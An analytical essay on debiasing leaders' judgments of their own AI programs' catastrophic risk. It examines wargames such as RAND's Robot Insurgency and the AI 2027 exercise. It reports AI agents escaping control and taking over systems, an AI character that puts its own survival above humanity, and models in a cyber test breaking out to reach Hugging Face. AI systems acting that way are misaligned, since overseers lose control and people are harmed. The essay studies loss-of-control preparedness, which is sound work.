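# Debiasing leaders' judgments of AI catastrophic risk through wargames and reframing

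## The discount on own-program AI risk, and how to tell whether it has been corrected

Leaders who oversee advanced AI programs weigh the risk that their own systems will cause a catastrophe against the risk that a competitor will get ahead. Some researchers think leaders give too little weight to the first risk, and have proposed several remedies. Officials can play through an AI crisis in a wargame. Advisers can describe the danger in new terms or brief leaders on what safety testers have found. Analysts can follow fixed procedures from intelligence work to expose hidden assumptions. Psychologists call such efforts debiasing, which means trying to bring a judgment closer to what the evidence supports.

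*Own-program risk* is the chance that a country's or company's own AI development causes a catastrophe. A *rival threat* is the harm a leader expects if a competitor gets ahead in AI. Much of the worry about own programs concerns *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop or reverse what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set loss of control beside two dangers familiar to strategists from earlier arms races, being overtaken and going to war. They think policymakers, who have no experience of an AI far more capable than humans, are likely to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

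The *discount* means giving the risk from one's own AI program less weight than a rival threat of equal probability and harm. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might likewise accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" sooner than fall behind a rival. Their forecast does not quite describe the discount, because an official who thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction, and much more likely, could accept that risk while weighing both dangers by the same standard.

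### A model of the choice

A small formula separates these cases. Suppose a leader gives each available option a score and picks the option with the lowest one:

score = *d* × p(own catastrophe) × harm of the catastrophe + p(rival wins) × harm of the rival's win

Each product of a probability and a harm is an expected loss, and *d* is the discount on losses from the leader's own program. At *d* = 1, the leader gives those losses the same weight as equal losses caused by a rival. At *d* = 0.5, they get half the weight.

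Both probabilities depend on the option. Racing ahead makes an own-program catastrophe more likely, say by an amount *a*, and makes a rival's win less likely, by an amount *b*. Comparing the scores for racing and for slowing down, the leader races when

*d* < (*b* × harm of the rival's win) / (*a* × harm of the catastrophe)

The right-hand side is a break-even value. If it is greater than 1, a leader will race even with no discount. If it is lower than the leader's *d*, the leader slows down despite the discount. Correcting the discount changes what the leader does only when the break-even value falls between *d* and 1.

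The discount is also hard to observe because the formula multiplies *d*, the probability and the harm together. A leader who halves the weight of a catastrophe reaches the same score, and makes the same choice, as one who sincerely thinks it half as likely. The second leader is not discounting anything and may have good grounds for the lower estimate. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), loss-of-control scenarios have only weak plausibility on present evidence, though policymakers should read that as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling".

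The proposed remedies act on different terms of the formula. A briefing on red-team findings (a red team looks for ways a system can fail) bears on p(own catastrophe). A wargame makes the harm more concrete, and it may also raise a player's estimate of the probability by showing a route to disaster that the player had never considered. Structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures from intelligence work, make analysts write out their assumptions, which can shift either probability in either direction. Presenting loss of control as a way of losing the race targets *d* itself. A leader who comes to see an AI that nobody controls as one more winner to fear moves the catastrophe from the discounted half of the formula to the other half, without learning anything new about its likelihood.

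### Varying only the source of the danger

To isolate *d*, an experimenter has to hold the probability and the harm fixed and vary only the source of the danger. One group of officials might read about a disaster that begins when their own country's AI escapes its operators, and another about a disaster that a rival causes with superior AI. Both disasters would have the same stated probability, deaths and loss of national power. Everyone then says how much they would spend, or how long a delay they would accept, to remove the danger. If the officials who read about the rival consistently offer more, the difference measures the discount. If the two groups offer the same, there is no discount to correct, even if both offer little.

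This source-neutral test has a precedent in research on peace talks. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, describe an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a real peace plan that Israelis had written. They rated the same plan less favourably when the experimenters attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government.

Harm is harder to hold fixed in an experiment about AI than in one about a peace plan. A leader may feel that defeat by a rival brings a humiliation that an accident at home does not, and is entitled to count that as a difference in harm. Officials may also disbelieve the probabilities they are given, so the experimenter has to ask them afterwards what probabilities they had in mind.

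Giving priority to the rival threat can also be reasonable. If the rival will race whatever anyone else does, a leader who slows down falls behind and removes only part of the danger, because an uncontrolled AI from abroad could harm everyone too. In the formula, *a* shrinks, *b* grows, and the break-even value can pass 1. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that either pause or race at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. They calculate how bad loss of control must look before a state gains by pausing, separately for a rival that pauses and a rival that races. When both states see too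 little harm in it to gain by pausing, which happens most easily when they are neck and neck, a race is the only stable outcome. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay Rendall and colleagues criticise, argued that a lead helps safety because the country in front can use part of it to work more carefully. None of this reasoning needs a *d* below 1. A decision to race therefore doesn't prove the discount, and an exercise that persuades a leader not to race has corrected an error only if the leader's estimates moved toward the evidence or the leader now weighs equal dangers from home and abroad equally.

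### Correction and persuasion

*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) defines a bias as a deviation from an objective standard. A person's judgments can deviate by contradicting each other or by being wrong about the world. The discount is a contradiction, since the leader gives the same loss two different weights. Misjudging the probability of loss of control would be an error about the world, and an evaluator needs some idea of the right figure to call it an error. There is no agreed figure, and expert opinion on the likelihood varies greatly (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). An evaluator can therefore check whether a leader treats equal dangers equally, but cannot count a higher estimate as an improvement just because it is higher.

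Persuasion moves a judgment in a direction chosen beforehand, whereas a sound debiasing procedure should lower the estimate of someone who exaggerates own-program risk as readily as it raises the estimate of someone who underestimates it. A practical check is to recruit alarmed participants as well as complacent ones. If everybody comes out more worried, including those who started with the highest estimates, persuasion is the likelier explanation.

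Soll and colleagues count reframing as debiasing, meaning describing the same information in a way that brings out its importance or clears up a misunderstanding. Their example is a chart of the money a retiree would have over the years under different dates for starting social security. They don't count supplying new facts, because people may already be doing the best they can with the facts they have. By this standard, a better presentation of test results a leader has already seen may debias, while a briefing on new results only informs. Soll and colleagues also accept methods that push everyone toward one outcome, such as saving more, where a blunt method is appropriate. Such methods suit AI racing badly, because whether a state should slow down depends on what its rival will do.

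### Belief, exercise and office

Evaluators can look for an effect in what people say (*stated belief*), in what they choose in a game (*exercise choice*) or in what they do in office (*real decision*).

Surveys measure stated belief. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey around an event at Harvard. One question repeats a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll of American voters, 70% of respondents agreed with the statement, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing. The question also doesn't mention a rival, so agreement could rise a lot without any change in the discount on own-program risk.

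An exercise makes people face trade-offs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe no less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. In exploratory analyses, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind.

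The pattern resembles a leader watching the rival and ignoring the danger at home, but the result does not give a value for *d*. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas loss of control could harm everyone, and the game did not include an equal danger from the opponent for comparison. The participants were also not officials.

Leaders' decisions on budgets, safety rules and export licences do not always match what they say, so judging an exercise by its exit survey could be partly misleading. Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200, a highly capable AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

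Any correction also has to last, because an official may face the relevant decision a year after the wargame. Soll and colleagues report that people can apply statistical principles learned in a laboratory to new subjects, but that the benefit tends to fade over weeks. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, say that an intervention is useful outside the laboratory only if its effect lasts and carries over to other contexts. A questionnaire given at the end of the wargame does not test whether it does either.

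### What psychologists know about debiasing

Psychology gives some reason to expect leaders to give more weight to the threat from a rival than to the risk from their own AI program. Kahneman and Renshon reviewed the known biases of judgment and noticed that nearly all of them favour hawkish choices, meaning more suspicion and hostility and less cooperation than an objective observer would think right. Some of these biases would make the danger from a leader's own program look smaller. People exaggerate their control over events, and even bet more willingly on a die when they roll it themselves. They are also too optimistic about their own ventures. Owners of new small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but about a third of such businesses succeed.

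Other biases would make the rival threat look larger. One is pseudo-certainty, the habit of focusing on the later stage of a two-stage danger and forgetting that the earlier stage may never happen. When Israelis debated returning the Sinai to Egypt in the 1970s, opponents stressed how much the territory would matter in a war. They were considering P(losing | war), but the relevant quantity was P(losing | war) × P(war), and returning the land could itself make war less likely. A leader makes the same mistake by focusing on what a rival would do after winning the AI race and ignoring the chance that the rival wins. Fear of a certain loss has a similar effect. Most people prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $900, and a leader who regards falling behind as certain may gamble on an unsafe program for the same reason.

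These biases mostly distort the two probabilities rather than *d*, which matters for choosing a remedy. Kahneman and Renshon present the pattern only as a set of hypotheses, rely on experiments that did not involve conflict, and call it "intriguing" at most.

In *Debiasing*, Larrick (2004) distinguishes motivational, cognitive and technological strategies for reducing bias. Motivational strategies, such as paying people for accuracy or requiring them to explain themselves, do little unless people already know how to do better. In one experiment that Soll and colleagues describe, people paid for accuracy were more likely to tinker with a reliable formula, and did worse as a result. Technological aids such as statistical models bring larger gains, but people resist adopting them. Larrick considers this resistance general, and it must be worse with a head of government, whom nobody can oblige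 to use a decision aid. Warnings are weak too, since people spot biases in others much more easily than in themselves.

The best-known cognitive strategy is to "consider the opposite". *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested it in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. It reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a suggested figure influenced experts' estimates less when the experts listed arguments against it. A leader who is sure that the rival is the main danger could apply the strategy by writing down how the home program might fail first. However, the strategy does not always change decisions. *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019), a systematic review,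 includes a study that found it had no effect on decision outcomes.

Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in educational settings, with 10,941 participants, and found a small average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Sellier and colleagues (2019), using a business case modelled on the Challenger launch, found that the benefits can carry over to a decision that people do not know is a test. Soll and colleagues think training works best when it concerns a specific task that people will face soon and perhaps repeatedly. Weather forecasters, who have training, incentives and timely feedback, judge probabilities very well within their own field, but well-calibrated experts who switch to an unfamiliar topic do as badly as everyone else. Leaders judging the chance of an AI catastrophe have no similar series of past forecasts to learn from.

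## AI wargames for officials: how they run and what players choose

In a wargame, people play decision-makers and face the consequences of their choices. AI wargames for officials are mostly tabletop exercises, in which players talk through a scenario that a facilitator presents in turns. They give leaders something close to practice for an event that has never happened. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, runs a well-documented series called Infinite Potential. In October 2025, Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations.

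Japan's finance minister said in October 2026 that the G7 countries intend to hold tabletop drills on AI risks, though officials have not announced a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). The same month, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a disaster.

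### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

One RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, deals directly with loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the US president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of one department but need not imitate anyone who has led it. A run takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume technology and world politics have otherwise changed little.

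The first turn opens with an unexplained cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions, and then the players advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

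The players had no evidence of who was responsible, so they argued over suspects, and their advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation, so the players had to choose between confronting China and working with it.

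The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They weren't sure whether the government could shut down connected machines on a large scale, or which infrastructure it should disconnect first. Because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive measures.

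In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through digital systems around the world and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. In every run the players wanted to strike back, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also thought cooperation with China was vital and wished that a back channel to Beijing already existed. The players still worried that hostile states would exploit the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter them. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that cooperation would rely on. Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

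The facilitator then asks the players to look back at the advice they gave in the first turn. In some runs the players also "backcast", working backwards from the disaster to what could have prevented it. This exercise comes closest to addressing own-program risk, because the rest of the game begins after control has been lost. Two groups that tried it discussed building shutdown switches into networked products, and raised worries about security and civil rights.

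In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI-enabled defences against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted a plan for developing them rapidly even during a crisis. That may well be sound advice, but it suggests that a vivid AI disaster in a wargame won't necessarily make officials favour a slowdown.

Fifty people played in the four runs, and about a third of them had worked in government. The groups differed a great deal, according to figures from Smith and colleagues. The table adds totals to those figures.

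| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, and everyone in the fourth was a current or former official. Smith and colleagues do not compare the officials' choices with the analysts'. To find officials, RAND started with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies with national security duties, people recommended by invitees or RAND experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This list probably left out many officials who consider the subject a distraction, the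 people a debiasing exercise would most need to reach.

### What the culprit changes

The differences in the players' first-turn advice are not evidence of a discount. The turn resembles the source-neutral test in that the 26 deaths stay the same whether the players suspect China, terrorists or an AI agent. But the discount concerns how much weight a danger gets, and the players differed in the kind of response they chose. Someone who weighed all dangers equally would still treat China differently from stray software, because the prospect of retaliation can deter a government but not a program that nobody controls.

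The scenario also doesn't reveal whose agents they are. Players asked for a way to trace the agents' origin or owner, and some wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. As far as the players can tell, the AI comes from outside, like a foreign enemy. They didn't build it and don't have to decide whether to keep building it. The game therefore shows how officials might respond to loss of control, but provides little evidence of how much weight they would give beforehand to the chance that their own program will cause it.

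The players' arguments about attribution suggest how the discount could do harm in a crisis. A government that readily suspects its rival but seldom its own laboratories could spend the first week preparing to confront the one country whose help it needs. All four groups discussed whether China was involved, as a real committee would. It would be a mistake to settle on China because the other explanation is harder to imagine, but Smith and colleagues do not report how likely the players thought each explanation was.

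### Two Moonshots

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players discuss the threat from a rival's AI program together with the risks of their own. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In the second turn, a leading American company declares that it has crossed a threshold it equates with AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

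Players who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China recommended countering Chinese progress or accelerating American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with Beijing. Many practical proposals favoured speed. Participants often called for capital investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

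The players also disagreed about how long the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. In the model of the choice, a leader races if their *d* is below a break-even value, and that value rises with the harm they expect from a rival's win. Suppose racing makes a catastrophe from the country's own program 5 percentage points more likely and a rival's win 20 points less likely. If the rival's win would do a tenth of the harm of the catastrophe, the break-even value is (20 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.4. A player with no discount then advises slowing down, and a player with *d* = 0.3 advises racing. If the rival's win would be permanent and do half the harm of the catastrophe, the break-even value is 2, and both players advise racing, so their advice no longer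 shows which of them has the discount.

It is also unclear whether players arrived with settled weights and based their advice on them, or first decided what to do about China and then found reasons for it. A questionnaire before the first turn would help distinguish these possibilities. If the weights came first, the game mostly revealed an existing disagreement, which is useful to researchers but does not correct anyone's judgment.

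### A pandemic and a national champion

In other RAND exercises, people cause the disaster with the help of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed over whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them altogether, and over whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Like the hardened cyberdefences in Robot Insurgency, surveillance is useful no matter who is responsible, and players can agree on it without settling whether to restrict AI development.

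Three exercises in Europe came closer to the awkward problem of risk from a government's own AI program. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed them for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, an equally capable competing model appeared with few safeguards. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it, and the government lost the influence it had had over FlowGPT.

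The officials found that acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure of governance and facing the political and economic consequences of turning on a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on the developer's assessment, which might be biased. Either problem can hold back a leader who does not discount the risk at all. Debiasing would not remove a leader's reluctance to expose an earlier mistake, but two of the officials' proposals might reduce it. They wanted governments to build the technical capacity to evaluate AI risks independently, and to agree beforehand on the point at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. A threshold set in advance would apply to a government's national champion as well as to a foreign company.

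### Playing out a whole race

The scenario in Intelligence Rising begins earlier, while governments and companies are still deciding how fast to go. The game started in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019. Four or more teams play countries such as the United States and China, and companies such as Google and Baidu, that compete to build radically transformative AI. The designers want to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Raising awareness is persuasion rather than debiasing, even if the awareness is justified.

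Facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024 and drew their lessons from memory. They recall that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended on international cooperation. These lessons are suggestive, but facilitators who know what a game is meant to teach will more easily remember the sessions that taught it. The designers promised a separate evaluation of the participants. Without its results, it is unknown whether the game raises awareness as intended.

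The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which imagines how AI that improves itself could become superhuman. In one ending the leading countries slow down, and in another they race. Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI in the exercise. There were about a dozen players, including one as the US president, one as a chief of staff and one man representing the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. AI abilities grew at the speed that *AI 2027* forecasts, regardless of how the players used them.

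Before play, Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human values or one with mixed goals, so the human players cannot assume that the AI will betray them and have to consider how they would find out whether it will. Adler acknowledges that a human playing a superintelligence can only come up with human plans.

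In his title, Adler reports that his beliefs changed, but he already thought, as many in the field do, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as their developers want. His account therefore cannot show how the game would affect a sceptic.

Two sessions of variants of the exercise show how much the outcome depends on the roles. In one, the designers made the US government far more worried and competent than they expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily, because China had little to offer an American side that was ahead and did not fear a takeover. Two sessions are too few to support conclusions about diplomacy. The designers also wrote the concern about loss of control into the government's role, so the sessions explored the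 effects of that concern and did not try to produce it.

### What RAND recorded

All these exercises yield evidence about what players choose in an exercise, mostly as notes. In each run of Robot Insurgency, a dedicated notetaker recorded the issues the players discussed and the capabilities and plans they asked for, including things the discussion only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and judged which questions the players' decisions had depended on. The findings are therefore the analysts' interpretation of a conversation. They would be firmer if players had also written down their own choices before the discussion began, since the most senior or talkative members of any committee can sway the others.

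The number of players can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Players in the same room influence each other, so the 119 in Viral Uplift amount to ten discussions and the 50 in Robot Insurgency to four. Smith and colleagues also changed the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible when developing a game but makes the runs harder to compare.

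Smith and colleagues do not describe a survey of the players' beliefs before and after the game, a control group that read the same material without playing, or a follow-up with players months later. RAND ran the exercises to learn which questions officials would ask in a crisis, which capabilities they would find missing, and which plans they would want to have ready. A two-hour discussion with the right people can answer those questions reasonably well. It cannot show whether a player's estimate of own-program risk rose or fell, whether any change was an improvement, or whether it lasted after the game.

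RAND intends to run Robot Insurgency again with modifications, for example by letting players attribute the attack quickly. With little extra effort, it could also tell some groups in the second turn that the agents had escaped from an American laboratory, and others that they had escaped from a Chinese one. Each player would then privately record how long a pause in American AI development they would support. A difference between the groups would be better evidence of the discount than RAND can get from discussion notes, though it would not be an exact measure, since a pause at home does less about a Chinese laboratory.

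### Who decides that the AI goes rogue

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the AI agents turned out to be out of control because RAND had written the scenario that way. Smith and colleagues say they "chose to lean into" the risk of losing control of AI. They concede that nobody knows how this might happen, but think it is worth addressing because people often describe its potential scale as very large. Girven says the series aims for preparedness, not prediction.

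A wargame that starts from loss of control is useful for planning, just as a fire drill is useful without any estimate of how often buildings burn. It is less useful for correcting leaders' judgments, because the script contains no evidence that loss of control is likely. The probability of a catastrophe through loss of control is P(control lost) × P(catastrophe | control lost). The scenario sets the first factor to 1 and lets players explore the second.

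Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a program will escape control and a 30% chance that an escape would end in catastrophe, for an overall risk of 0.6%. After two hours of watching every countermeasure fail, the official might reasonably raise the 30% to 80%, making the overall risk 1.6%. An official who leaves thinking that catastrophe is probable has forgotten the 2%. This is pseudo-certainty again, and here it would exaggerate own-program risk. A game can still give players good reason to revise the 2% if it shows them a plausible route to losing control that they had not considered. Robot Insurgency hardly does so, since it starts after the escape.

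Sean Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, makes a broader complaint in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026). Responding to Curi's report on the AI companies, he argues that their rehearsals repeat a script that has failed in cybersecurity for thirty years. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster or out of fear of the scenario. He adds that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence, reasoning that serious people would not rehearse for something unreal. His argument means that the spread of AI wargames tells us little about how likely the events in them are, though it does not show that the danger is small.

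The same caution applies when players agree. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 RAND games about AI and the economy, and players in nearly all of them warned of rapid mass displacement of workers. But one of the two scenarios was called Economic Crisis, and players who accept a premise for the sake of the game will agree on much of what follows from it.

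Designers have some ways to reduce their control over the story. In the AI Futures exercise, dice determine the AI's character, but the designers set the odds according to how likely they think misalignment is. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were not trying to reach any particular ending in *AI 2027*, and they planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But they also say that wargames informed the scenario, which now sets the pace of the exercise. Tabletop exercises also informed *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), in which members of the same group recommend that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040. If a game and a forecast share their assumptions, their agreement adds little support to either. The designers of the European exercises used a more independent source, basing their scenario on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

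In a fairer set of games for debiasing, players would sometimes do worse because they feared their own program too much. In one version, the strange behaviour in the data centre would turn out to be an ordinary fault, and the country that shut everything down would be worse off for it. In another, Chinese officers would turn out to have directed the apparently rogue agents, and the offer to cooperate with Beijing would have been a blunder. Players who meet only Robot Insurgency can learn to always blame the AI, but meeting all the versions would make them weigh the evidence each time.

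### An AI agent as the opponent

A wargame can just as easily make the threat from a rival more vivid. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an exercise with members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played the United States in a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. Each side divided its tokens among ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI software that plans logistics. The lawmakers spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupted them for roughly three to five days, and later turned to the logistics software, which the lawmakers had left undefended.

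In this game, AI is a weapon in a rival's hands. The CSIS account opens with an incident in an American program, in which OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test found internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The lawmakers did not play through anything like that. Defense One (2026) reported that at the exercise, Representative Michael McCaul spoke of the destruction that Anthropic's Mythos model could cause "in the wrong hands" and put China three to five months behind. This one remark fits the game's premise that the danger lies in who holds the AI, but it cannot show what he learned from the game.

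CSIS wants Congress to test draft laws against agents like this one, and believes the game showed how effectively one can mimic Beijing. The evidence for that is thin. CSIS notes that the agent's moves resemble past Chinese operations, but it had trained the agent on those operations, so some resemblance was to be expected whether or not Beijing would act that way in 2027. A different model, or the same one with different instructions, might have attacked other targets, so lawmakers who drafted a bill around a single game could end up defending against attacks peculiar to one piece of software.

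## Whether playing out a scenario changes what people believe

RAND's notes on Robot Insurgency record what the players advised, but not how much two hours of play changed their beliefs. Studies of games about climate change and naval history measured this better by giving players questionnaires before and after. A few researchers have also run wargames as controlled experiments, and their methods could directly test leaders' tendency to discount the risk from their own programs.

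### How a game could change a mind

Perla and McGrady, analysts at the US Center for Naval Analyses, argue in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that much of a wargame's power comes from the way people absorb stories. They rely on a psychological account in which readers at first believe everything in a story and only then sort fact from fiction. In one experiment, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became the first American president or a suspenseful one that left his election in doubt. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he was the first president, although they already knew it. Perla and McGrady concede that the experiment "doesn't prove much". They also repeat a report that Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* affected President Clinton more than anything official sources had told him about biological terrorism. Clinton then asked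 intelligence experts how credible the book was.

Perla and McGrady think that playing a game weakens disbelief more than reading a story does, because players have to act on the scenario. This is a little hard to reconcile with their claim that people check a story harder when they will have to act on it. Perhaps a game gives players the feeling of acting without the real stakes that would make them check. Either way, an official who regards loss of control as science fiction must treat it as fact during the game.

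Players also see the results of their own choices. In World Climate, a role-play that more than 42,000 people have tried, participants represent countries at the UN climate talks and pledge cuts in emissions. A facilitator enters the pledges into a computer model called C-ROADS, which shows the expected warming within about a second. The first round of pledges always falls short of the 2 °C goal, often leaving warming of about 3.3 °C by 2100, and the players want to know why. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, speculate that people resist frightening messages from others but accept fear that comes from watching their own decisions fail. An AI wargame could do the same by letting players skip a safety test and lose control several turns later. Robot Insurgency doesn't offer this experience because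 it starts after the escape.

Playing the rival can also change what people believe. Perla and McGrady expect players to develop empathy for the people they play. Students at the US Naval War College, divided into red and blue teams, refight the 1944 battle of Leyte Gulf, and on average they agreed that the game had changed their opinion of the strength of Japan's plan. An American official who played the Chinese government might conclude that its leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI, or that they would be strongly tempted to race. The first conclusion would make China look less threatening and the second more threatening, but the official could not tell from the game which is true of the real government.

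People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. When its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, imagining them made the disease seem more likely. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining them made it seem less likely. Software agents with unknown goals are probably hard to picture too, so an exercise that leaves players struggling to see how the catastrophe would unfold might lower their estimates of its likelihood.

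Most of these mechanisms make a catastrophe feel worse, which Perla and McGrady consider an advantage. They think people base budgets on probabilities, but consequences drive their emotions and values. In their view, an absorbing game lets players set probabilities aside and face the consequences. This may help a leader who has never seriously considered how bad loss of control could be, but not one who misjudges how likely it is.

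### When a change is not a correction

Perla and McGrady warn that designers can implant false beliefs in players, citing Dark Winter, a June 2001 game about a smallpox attack in which former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Perla and McGrady consider that rate far too high, and it made the epidemic almost unstoppable. Nunn later described to Congress three weeks of "simulated shock, stress, and horror". He may well have learned something true about the country's poor preparation, but playing gave him no way to notice that the rate was wrong.

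Designers can also mislead by omission. Perla and McGrady call a game a "sanitary fantasy" if nobody misbehaves and nothing embarrassing goes wrong on the home side. They imagine a game about the Iraq war that leaves out the abuses by American guards at Abu Ghraib prison. An AI race game makes a similar omission if the home side's AI always works as promised. Discounting the risk from the home side's own program is then built into the rules, and players can practise ignoring the danger without knowing it.

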